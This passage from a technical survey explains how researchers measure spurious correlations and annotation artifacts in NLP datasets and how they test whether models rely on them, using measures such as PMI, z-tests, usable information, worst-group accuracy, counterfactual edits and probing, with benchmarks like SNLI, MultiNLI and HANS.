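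Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word-label count before computing PMI. In the example, this reduces the one-off word's PMI to 0.01 bits and the frequent word's only to 0.47. Adding a different number would produce a different ranking. Even after this correction, the five strongest words for contradiction in SNLI each occurred in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many different cues.

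The odds ratio compares hypotheses that contain the word with those that don't:

OR = [p(y | w) / (1 − p(y | w))] / [p(y | no w) / (1 − p(y | no w))]

In the example, the odds of a contradiction are 1 to 1 with the word and about 1 to 2 without it, so the ratio is about 2. A ratio of 1 means no association. The odds ratio is easier than PMI to compare across datasets with different label frequencies. If 90% of examples share a label, a word that occurs only with that label has a PMI of just 0.15 bits with it, but an infinite odds ratio. An infinite ratio also arises for words that occur only once, so analysts usually avoid it by adding a small constant to every count.

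Neither measure takes proper account of how much evidence there is. Gardner and colleagues, who hold that no single word should predict the label, use a significance test instead:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among the word's n occurrences, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI. For the word in the example, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167 and the denominator is √(0.222 / 1,000) = 0.0149, so z is about 11.2. Testing 28,000 words at the usual thresholds would produce many false positives, so Gardner and colleagues divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that appears in contradictions half the time passes this threshold after about 200 occurrences.

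The three measures can rank the same words very differently. The table below compares three invented words in a dataset of 550,000 hypotheses in which each label is equally common.

| Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI (bits, without smoothing) | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.58 | infinite | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.58 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 35% | 0.07 | 1.1 | 11.2 |

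Of the three words, the one with five occurrences ranks highest by PMI and odds ratio but fails the significance test. The other two have the same z-statistic, although one is a fairly strong cue and the other barely changes the odds. A z-statistic measures how certain it is that a correlation exists, so a benchmark should report it with the size of the correlation and the number of examples affected.

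Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words in SNLI than they would have by ranking words by PMI, including very common ones such as "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. They also found evidence that such words affect models. When they gave single words to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, it assigned 8 to 15 percentage points more probability to a label for words with a high z than for words with a low z.

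Román Jaimes treats common phrases as noise. He started from local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by the number of times the word and label occur together. In SNLI, the top two-word sequence for contradiction by this measure was "in the", with a share of only 42%. After he replaced that count with its logarithm, "nobody is" came first, and every sequence in the top 15 had a share of at least 83%. However, "in the" would have a z of about 33 by Gardner and colleagues' formula. A ranking that favours strong cues suits Román Jaimes's aim, which was a short list of recognisable artifacts to correct with new examples, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a dataset is free of bias.

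All these formulas work for any feature that an example either has or lacks. In SNLI, half the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments, so the cue is very strong, but it covers only about 3% of the dataset.

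The formulas miss any cue that depends on a combination of features nobody thought to list. In Eisenstein's balanced set of four sentences, which includes "it was great" and "it wasn't disappointing", each word on its own has a PMI of 0, an odds ratio of 1 and a z of 0, yet two words together determine the label.

### Measuring usable information

Ordinary mutual information has another limitation, which is that it ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted text contains as much information about its label as the original, but a classifier can't learn anything from it. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, counts only what a chosen family of models 𝒱 can extract:

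I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

The second term is the lowest average value of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any model f in the family can achieve, where f[X](Y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label Y given the text X. The first term is the same quantity for models that receive an empty text. The difference is the number of bits by which the text reduces the model's uncertainty.

A researcher trains one model with the texts and one without them, then compares their predictions on held-out examples. The comparison also works for single examples. If the model without the text gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 and the model with the text gives it 0.9, the text provides log₂(0.9 / 0.333), or 1.43 bits, of information about the label. If the text lowers the probability to 0.1, the value is −1.74 bits, so the example is misleading for that family of models.

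Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turn this measure into a set of tests for datasets, modelled on the small automatic tests that programmers run on software. The user names a feature Φ, such as the swear words in a tweet, and masks everything else, or masks the feature and keeps the rest. Each test compares an amount of usable information with a small tolerance, normally 0.01 bits:

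- **Viability:** the text contains usable information about the label.
- **Applicability:** the feature alone contains some.
- **Non-exclusivity:** the text without the feature contains some.
- **Insufficiency:** the full text adds information to the feature.
- **Necessity:** the full text adds information to the text without the feature.

Each of the five tests has an opposite, making ten in all. For SNLI, Zhang and colleagues required that the words shared by premise and hypothesis should not help predict the label. They trained T5-base, a 2019 Google language model, on the shared words alone and obtained 0.289 bits of usable information, compared with 0.969 bits from the full text. SNLI failed the test because the shared words carried about 30% of that information.

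Whether it should have had to pass is debatable, since Joshi and colleagues consider word overlap necessary for recognising many entailments. The masked input also shows which words are shared, not just how many, so the 0.289 bits include any information those particular words carry.

Whether a dataset passes the insufficiency test can depend on the tolerance. A dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither passed at a tolerance of 0.01 bits but failed at 0.1. The tweets contained 0.649 bits of usable information, of which a list of offensive words accounted for 0.563. Zhang and colleagues regard the result as partly desirable, because swear words should help identify some hate speech, but these words should not account for almost everything a model can learn.

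Developers train language models to give the kind of answer people like with preference datasets, in which people have marked the better of two answers. Using the tests, Zhang and colleagues also found that a less familiar artifact, the difference in length between the two answers, was common in these datasets.

Usable information can capture combinations of words that a count of single words misses, and it measures features as different as length and vocabulary on one scale. But the result depends on both the dataset and the model family, and a stronger family may extract more information from the same data. Researchers also have to specify each feature in advance and decide whether it should be informative.

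### Attempts at a single quality score

A single score would make datasets easier to compare. In *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP*, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022) took inspiration from indices of water, food and air quality. From 77 papers, they assembled 68 candidate parameters for such a score, including several of their own. The largest group, with 28 parameters, concerns how words and phrases are distributed across labels. Others cover vocabulary, similarity within and between examples, and similarity between the training and test sets. Mishra and colleagues describe the list as a first step towards a metric.

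No such score became standard, probably because the parameters are hard to combine. They have no common unit, since some are simple counts and others are observations about models, such as failure at multi-step reasoning. Any total would require weights, and two reasonable sets of weights could rank the same datasets differently. For some parameters, it is also unclear whether a higher or lower value is better. Mishra and colleagues consider test examples too easy if they closely resemble the training data and too hard if they are very different, but nobody knows how similar they should be.

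The evidence for individual parameters is also thin. One parameter, vocabulary size divided by dataset size, rests on a comparison between SNLI and MultiNLI, which has more varied language and whose hypotheses alone reveal less about the labels, but the two corpora differ in many other ways. The ratio also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because new examples mostly repeat old words, so it would penalise large datasets even if their bias stayed the same. An air-quality index can rely on the known health effects of pollutants, but a comparable index for datasets would need proof that its score predicts how badly models trained on the data fail on other data. It would also have to settle the dispute over which correlations are spurious.

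### Word cues in benchmarks for language models

Researchers developed most of these measures for datasets like SNLI, which are used to both train and test models. Developers now mostly use benchmarks to test large language models (LLMs) already trained on other text. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) examined 19 such benchmarks, which cover subjects including causal, legal, moral and spatial reasoning. Within each benchmark, every question has the same possible answers, such as "yes" and "no".

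The researchers described each question by its single words, either alone or together with its two-word sequences. They did the same with tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Counting each of these four in three ways gave twelve sets of features, and a thirteenth set measured readability and variety of vocabulary. For each benchmark, they trained logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, on part of the questions. They chose the best settings on a second part and measured success on a third.

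Because the number of possible answers varied from two to seven, they reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two equally common answers, a classifier that is right 60% of the time has a κ of 0.2, and one that is right 80% of the time has a κ of 0.6. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two of them, one testing spatial inference and the other testing legal reasoning about corporate lobbying.

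A classifier that adds up word weights can't reason about space or law, so these benchmarks clearly contain cues. The low scores on the other ten are weaker evidence that those benchmarks lack cues, since Pacchiardi and colleagues tested only a narrow range of features. Some benchmarks were also too small for a precise estimate, including two legal ones with 95 questions each.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also checked whether LLMs did better on the questions the researchers' classifiers had answered correctly. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better, but the researchers call the evidence inconclusive, partly because those questions could be easier.

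### Showing only the answer options

Many benchmarks give each question its own set of options, so a model can be shown the options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training questions where these existed, or on half of the test questions otherwise, and evaluated it on questions it had not trained on. The table gives the model's accuracies and the κ values calculated from them.

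| Benchmark | Content | Guessing | Options only | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag | Continuations of everyday scenes | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

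Two of these benchmarks were attempts to repair earlier ones. The revised TruthfulQA has only one wrong option per question, a change made after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, made up of questions that models were less able to answer from the options alone when prompted. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model to do this, it scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag (93% against 87%), so the filter had removed only the cues that models found without training.

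Wrong options written by language models may make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, and κ rose from 0.19 to 0.34. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the options.

Training also affects the measurement. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options without training it, and 41% after training. The higher score is better evidence of how much the options can indicate about the answers, but a model that has not been trained on the benchmark's format may never learn to use those cues.

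Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 LLMs the answer options without the questions for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All the models beat guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Letting the models reason before they answered improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it improved accuracy with the question included in at least 25.

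The researchers then sorted 180 of the written chains of reasoning by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

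Balepur and colleagues conclude that a model answering correctly without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the benchmark, since inferring the missing question takes skill. This conclusion depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. The reasoning passed three standard checks, but the researchers treat it as tentative evidence. They also can't rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data, although no inferred question matched an original word for word.

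*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses this distinction in its measure. In one of its examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* prompts LLMs to answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and flags an item only if they answer correctly but guess a different question. This should reduce false alarms, though it will miss a shortcut if the model also happens to guess the question.

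### Position cues in tests of AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply similar baselines to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In some benchmarks, a model must read the record of a failed task and identify the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that use only a step's position, such as always choosing the last one, on 14 datasets from five benchmarks. On 34 airline-booking tasks that one small model failed, such a rule could score at most 0.88.

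The cue comes from how the benchmarks define the correct answer. Replaying the tasks confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests. For the rest, the label follows a convention and almost always marks the point where the agent gave up, usually the end. When the researchers counted only failures with a confirmed step, position rules did little better than chance.

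*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also restricts what a predictor can use. It proposes testing whether a model follows such a cue by moving the cue within the same record while leaving the error where it was. If the model's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

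## Measuring whether a model relies on the bias

Researchers measure a model's reliance on a cue in four main ways. They test the model on examples where the cue points to the wrong label, compare its accuracy across groups of examples, edit the cue out of a text to see whether the prediction changes, and look for the cue in the model's internal representations.

### Accuracy where the cue misleads

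A challenge set is a test set written or selected so that a given shortcut leads to wrong answers. An anti-biased test set reverses the correlation found in the training data. Researchers can take the examples from existing data. For instance, *Debiasing Masks* (2022) describes a negation set made up of only the entailed pairs with negation words in MultiNLI's validation data. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction gets these pairs wrong.

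A drop in accuracy is easiest to interpret if a second model, trained without the correlation, is evaluated on the same test. Chew, Lin and colleagues made this comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023). They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. A RoBERTa model trained on these reviews scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same correlation, but only 53.3% on unfiltered reviews containing either word. Another RoBERTa model, trained on unfiltered reviews, scored 95.6% on the same unfiltered test, so the first model's drop wasn't due to a harder test.

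The unfiltered reviews remove the correlation without reversing it. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a model that relies only on "book" and "movie" scores about 50% on them, but would score 0% on a fully reversed set. The same shortcut can therefore produce different scores, depending on how the cue and the label are related in the test data.

Testing a model during training can also show when it picks up a shortcut. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), accuracy rose quickly on biased examples and fell on anti-biased ones within the first 10,000 training steps.

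Without a comparison model, it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from the bias or from something else, such as the unfamiliar grammar in HANS. A high score can also mislead on the half of HANS where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because the correct label there is always "not entailed" and a model that always gives that label gets every pair right. Ravuru and Srivastava saw a milder version of this when they erased certain features from RoBERTa's internal representations. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs that test word overlap rose from 80.5% to 94.9%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from over 97% to 59%, and the overall score went down. Scores also vary between training runs. For three BERT models that differed only in their random seed, accuracy on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

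### Worst-group accuracy

A group consists of the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups by combining its three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group, entailments with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

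WGA = min_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i∈g} 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here n_g is the number of test examples in group g, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction ŷᵢ matches the label yᵢ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a test set has 9,000 typical examples, where the cue agrees with the label, and 1,000 counter-examples, where it doesn't. A model that correctly labels 96% of the typical examples and 55% of the counter-examples has an average accuracy of (8,640 + 550) / 10,000, or 91.9%. Its worst-group accuracy is 55%. Raising accuracy on the counter-examples to 80% would raise the average by only 2.5 points.

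Worst-group accuracy also sets a lower limit on accuracy if the proportions of the groups change, because the accuracy on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This limit holds only while the examples within each group stay similar. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy on bird photographs dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the smallest group changed.

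Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI to minimise average loss (ERM). The model averaged 82.5% accuracy on the test examples but scored 65.7% in the worst group. This gap did not appear on the training examples, where accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group. A group may also score poorly because its examples are hard or few, even if the model does not rely on the cue. When Sagawa and colleagues instead trained BERT to minimise the worst group's loss and stopped early, worst-group accuracy reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM with the same early stopping. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. The training method therefore caused at least part of the low worst-group score.

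Worst-group accuracy is imprecise when groups are small. In Ravuru and Srivastava's MultiNLI evaluation, the worst group, neutral pairs with negation, had only 87 examples. One more correct answer raises that group's accuracy by 1.1 points, and a measured accuracy of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Taking the lowest of six noisy scores also tends to understate the true worst-group accuracy.

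The groups also have to match the cue being tested. A model that relies on sentence length may have similar accuracy in all six negation groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* finds that the choice of groups strongly affects debiasing, and that some choices give worse results than no debiasing.

### Editing the cue out of a text

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to a text that alters one feature and leaves the rest, as far as possible, as it was. If x is the original text, x′ the edited one and y the label associated with the cue, the effect of the edit is

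Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

where p is the model's probability for that label. If removing "nobody" while keeping the contradiction lowers the model's probability of contradiction from 0.90 to 0.75, Δp is −15 percentage points. This can reveal reliance even when the predicted label stays the same.

Comparing two versions of one text gives more direct evidence of causation than comparing different texts, which may differ in many ways besides the cue. But it requires choosing the cue and writing the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava automated both tasks in UNMASK, a pipeline that takes 5,000 training examples and produces a list of patterns that a particular model uses.

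UNMASK first shows GPT-4o small batches of examples without their labels and asks it for surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains one of 21 negation words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't. For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code.

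The pipeline then applies Fisher's exact test to each pairing of pattern and label. The test uses four counts (examples with and without the pattern, and with and without the label) to calculate how likely such a strong association would be by chance. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so UNMASK also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which lowers the significance threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted associations are false. Each association must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the 30% of examples set aside for replication. From the associations that pass, the pipeline keeps ten patterns that score well on strength, frequency and precision.

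UNMASK examines a trained model only at this point. It takes examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label it suggests, and checks whether the model wrongly predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten MultiNLI patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, but something else in those examples might have caused the errors.

To rule this out, GPT-4o rewrites examples without the pattern while trying to preserve the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the old label. If the labels differ, GPT-4o rewrites the example again. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test.

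### The patterns that BERT and RoBERTa used

BERT used nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same results for all three random seeds. BERT's nine patterns amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three are versions of word overlap and several others involve negation. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean Δp (points) | Used by |
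|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

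Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation in a dataset. The general point is sound, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The pattern was tested on only 27 pairs, and its average effect was almost as large as that of negation words, which passed the test with 421 pairs. With a few hundred pairs, the same average effect would probably have been significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had little power (0.34), but they consider the small effect consistent with no real reliance.

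The difference between the models is better supported, because both received the same edited pairs. One contradiction pattern that BERT used combines a word such as "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. The t-statistic for this pattern was −3.13 for BERT and −0.11 for RoBERTa. Counting correlations in MultiNLI could not have predicted this difference.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 each from MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. The original label was still correct for 94 of them, 45 from MultiNLI and 49 from CivilComments. The five MultiNLI failures were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely" that softened a contradiction.

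Even a few such failures matter, because a competent model should change its prediction when the correct label changes. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model's probability of contradiction fell by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points even if the model used no shortcut, which is about the size of the effect for negation words. Borderline edits should have a smaller influence, but the reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, too few to correct the individual results.

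The edits may also leave part of the cue in place. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, the hypothesis "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" became "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot use the pagoda form". The code treated the negation as removed because its list contains "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". UNMASK therefore measures reliance on the listed words, not on negation in general.

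On CivilComments, both models used all ten patterns. Six of these contained terms for religious, racial or sexual groups, although UNMASK had no information about which groups each comment mentioned. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by about 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them isn't obviously a mistake. An edit can show that a feature affects a prediction, but whether the feature should affect it depends on the definition of spuriousness.

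Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to two datasets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where the patterns it found were lists of words like "superb" and "terrible". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test. BERT used none of them by UNMASK's standard, with average shifts of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because they don't count sentiment words as spurious.

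The null result shows that BERT doesn't need words such as "terrible" to recognise a review's verdict, but it may still use them. The edits had to keep each review's verdict, and the average IMDB review has 231 words and word fragments, so a negative review without "terrible" still contains plenty of other criticism. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the test with only one model and one random seed.

The pipeline has two main limits. It can only find biases that a simple line of code can express, which excludes those in topic or style. And when patterns occur together, GPT-4o removes several at once, so the measured shift is an upper bound on each pattern's effect. Cost is a smaller obstacle, at less than $10 for a full MultiNLI run. The search for patterns still found word overlap, negation and length when the open model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o.

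### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They did not test any reward models, so their results describe only the benchmark.

In the benchmark's Focus part, answers of more than 300 words were associated with rejection (odds ratio 6.4), as were answers with more than three bullet points (6.1). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with the chosen answer (22.7). In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

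The strongest association was in the safety part. In the replication data, when the prompt concerned personal information and an answer contained a refusal phrase, that answer was always the chosen one (odds ratio 161). Refusing may well be correct for such prompts, so the benchmark may be meant to reward it. The names of the Harry Potter houses were also associated with the chosen answer (3.6), which looks like a coincidence of topic. Testing whether a reward model uses any of these patterns would require edits that keep the answer's quality constant, which may be harder to check than an NLI label.

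### Looking inside the model

A language model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its final layer calculates the prediction from them. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can recover a feature of the text from these numbers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used probing in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* to check whether debiasing removes a bias from the representation.

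They compared ordinary BERT models with debiased ones on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. The debiasing methods use a weak model to capture the bias and make the main model concentrate on examples that the weak model gets wrong. One method multiplies the main model's usual loss on each example by a weight:

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

Here p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. If γ is 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 when p_b is 0.9 and 0.81 when p_b is 0.1.

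Mendelson and Belinkov then trained probes to detect, for instance, whether every word of a hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Half the examples had the feature. Besides accuracy, they measured compression, the number of bits needed to send the answers without the model's representation divided by the number needed with it. For 10,000 yes-or-no answers, a compression of 4 means 2,500 bits are enough. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

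On MultiNLI, the debiased model with the most extractable word-overlap bias correctly classified 74.0% of the non-entailed HANS pairs for word overlap, compared with 38.9% for ordinary BERT. Its compression for word overlap was 4.9, compared with 3.2 for BERT. All eight debiased models had higher compression than BERT, and increasing γ within one method raised it further. On FEVER, debiasing raised accuracy on a challenge set from 56.0% to as much as 62.2%, while compression for negation words rose slightly, from 2.97 to as much as 3.31.

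In six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, the bias was easier to extract from models that performed better on the challenge set. The exception was negation in MultiNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. Two methods improved the HANS accuracy of SNLI-trained models but made word overlap slightly harder to extract.

### Why extractable does not mean used

These results are stronger evidence against probing as a measure of reliance than against the debiasing methods. A probe detects whether information is present, but a model may need that information to avoid the shortcut, as Joshi and colleagues found when they erased word overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves write that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad.

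The results are evidence against the claim that these methods remove the bias from the model. A new final layer trained on the same representations with biased data could learn the shortcut again.

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) see a real weakness in the debiasing methods. They repeated the probing with three of them on MultiNLI and found that the compression for word overlap rose from 3.29 to between 3.68 and 4.34. They then trained BERT to give similar representations to examples with the same label but different biases, and different representations to examples with similar biases but different labels. This lowered the compression to 2.79, and they report higher accuracy on challenge sets than earlier methods. A model can therefore become more robust without the bias becoming easier to extract. Their probe still detected word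 overlap with 85.4% accuracy, however, so much of the information remained.

A probe is more informative when it doesn't detect the bias. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that if no linear classifier can detect the bias in a representation, a model whose final layer is linear can't use it. A more complex final layer might still detect it.

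*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested three debiasing strategies and found that debiasing can make a model rely more on hidden biases. A probe or challenge set for the original bias would not detect this.

Chew and colleagues compare representations before and after training instead of measuring extractability. Their neighbourhood analysis finds the words whose representations are closest to a target word's. Before the model was trained on the filtered Amazon reviews, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed", because the model had learned to represent "movie" much like a negative word.

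To measure such changes, they use a reference model f* trained on unbiased data. The spurious score of a word is

(1/K) Σᵢ |f*(Nᵢ before) − f*(Nᵢ after)|

where Nᵢ is the word's i-th nearest neighbour, K is 100 and f* gives the probability of a positive review. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which Chew and colleagues had not tied to either label, scored 0.03 both times.

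Real datasets seldom come with an unbiased reference model, so the potentially biased model itself served as the reference for those. Annotators agreed that 50% to 60% of the ten highest-scoring words in each of three datasets were spurious. One was "Canada" in a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, where 94% of the comments containing the word had the same label. Because about half the flagged words were wrong, the score is better suited to listing words for people to check than to measuring a dataset's bias.

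### When the measures disagree

Some disagreements between tests arise because a model can pass one test by becoming worse at the task. A model that gives every text the same prediction has a Δp of zero for every edit, yet does very badly in at least one group. This might partly explain what happened when Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on balanced groups. The model's reaction to edits fell by 62%, but its worst-group accuracy also fell, from 62.1% to 37.9%, and its overall MultiNLI accuracy dropped by 3.4 points.

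Measures can also conflict because of how they work. Chew and colleagues also trained only the final layer of RoBERTa on the filtered Amazon reviews. The spurious score had to be zero because the word representations could not change, but the final layer could still learn to use "book" and "movie". On IMDB, removing a few sentiment words from the text hardly affected BERT, whereas erasing the corresponding features from its representation removed much more information about sentiment.

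| Model | Result suggesting little or less reliance | Result suggesting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased BERT on MultiNLI (Mendelson and Belinkov) | Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs for word overlap: 74.0%, against 38.9% without debiasing | Compression for word overlap: 4.9, against 3.2 |
| BERT on MultiNLI, final layer retrained (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Average shift after edits: 62% smaller | Worst-group accuracy: 37.9%, against 62.1% before |
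| BERT on MultiNLI, pattern features erased (Ravuru and Srivastava) | HANS accuracy: 57.3%, against 52.4% before | Worst-group accuracy: 35.2%, against 62.1% before |
| RoBERTa on MultiNLI, ordinary training (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Four of ten patterns failed the edit test | All ten patterns went with more errors towards their associated label |
| RoBERTa on filtered Amazon reviews, only final layer trained (Chew and colleagues) | Spurious score: zero | Accuracy 12.2 points lower where the planted correlation was absent |
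| BERT on IMDB, ordinary training (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Average shift after removing sentiment words: 0.67 points | Accuracy after erasing the features from the representation: 72.2%, against 92.1% |

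## Benchmarks built on biases found in existing datasets

Most papers on debiasing methods use the same few benchmarks. Each starts from a dataset with a known bias and measures accuracy on examples where the corresponding shortcut fails. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares its debiasing method with eight earlier ones on four challenge sets: HANS, MNLI-hard, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS. Three of the four also appear in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* and *Debiasing Masks*, with the same training data.

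Two other common benchmarks, MultiNLI with negation groups and CivilComments-WILDS, use ordinary test examples. They divide these into groups and report worst-group accuracy.

The table gives recent scores for BERT after ordinary training (ERM). The figures for HANS and the two grouped datasets come from Ravuru and Srivastava, and the others from Li and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Shortcut that fails | Size | Score on ordinary test data | Score on the benchmark |
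|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | High word overlap means entailment | 30,000 pairs | 84.6% | 52.4% |
| MNLI-hard | The hypothesis alone gives the label | About 4,500 pairs | 84.5% | 77.0% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | The claim alone gives the verdict | 712 pairs in each of two versions | 85.6% | 55.1% and 63.1% |
| PAWS | High word overlap means the same question | 677 pairs | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| MultiNLI with negation groups | Negation means contradiction | 9,815 pairs, 87 of them in the worst group | 84.6% | 62.1% (worst group) |
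| CivilComments-WILDS | Naming a group of people means toxicity | About 269,000 training comments | 92.6% | 59.0% (worst group) |

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests for three shortcuts that models might learn from MultiNLI. Each shortcut leads a model to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in a certain way.

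The lexical overlap shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. One HANS item has the premise "The senators mentioned the artist" and the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators". Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that uses this shortcut would predict entailment. But the premise does not entail the hypothesis, because the artist may never have mentioned the senators.

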